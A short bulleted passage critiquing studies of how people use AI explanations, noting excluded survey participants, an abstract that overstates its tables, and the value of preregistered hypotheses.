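- **Many participants are missing from the results.** Martens and colleagues sent the survey about mislabelled pictures to 160 people and used 82 of the responses. Most of the others did not finish or failed an attention check. But the researchers also removed people who dismissed the classifier's answer without explaining it, and they may have been the hardest to convince.
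- **The abstract is stronger than the tables.** According to Hong and Roth's abstract, explanations consistently improved accuracy for people as well as for language models. On the three sets of follow-ups that language models had written freely, people's accuracy changed by −0.020, 0.010 and 0.000.
- **Readers can't tell which analyses the researchers planned.** Anyone who compares enough groups in enough ways will find a difference somewhere. Marusich and colleagues registered their hypotheses before the experiment and labelled the rest of their analysis exploratory, which is how readers can know that the finding about wrong predictions needs another test.
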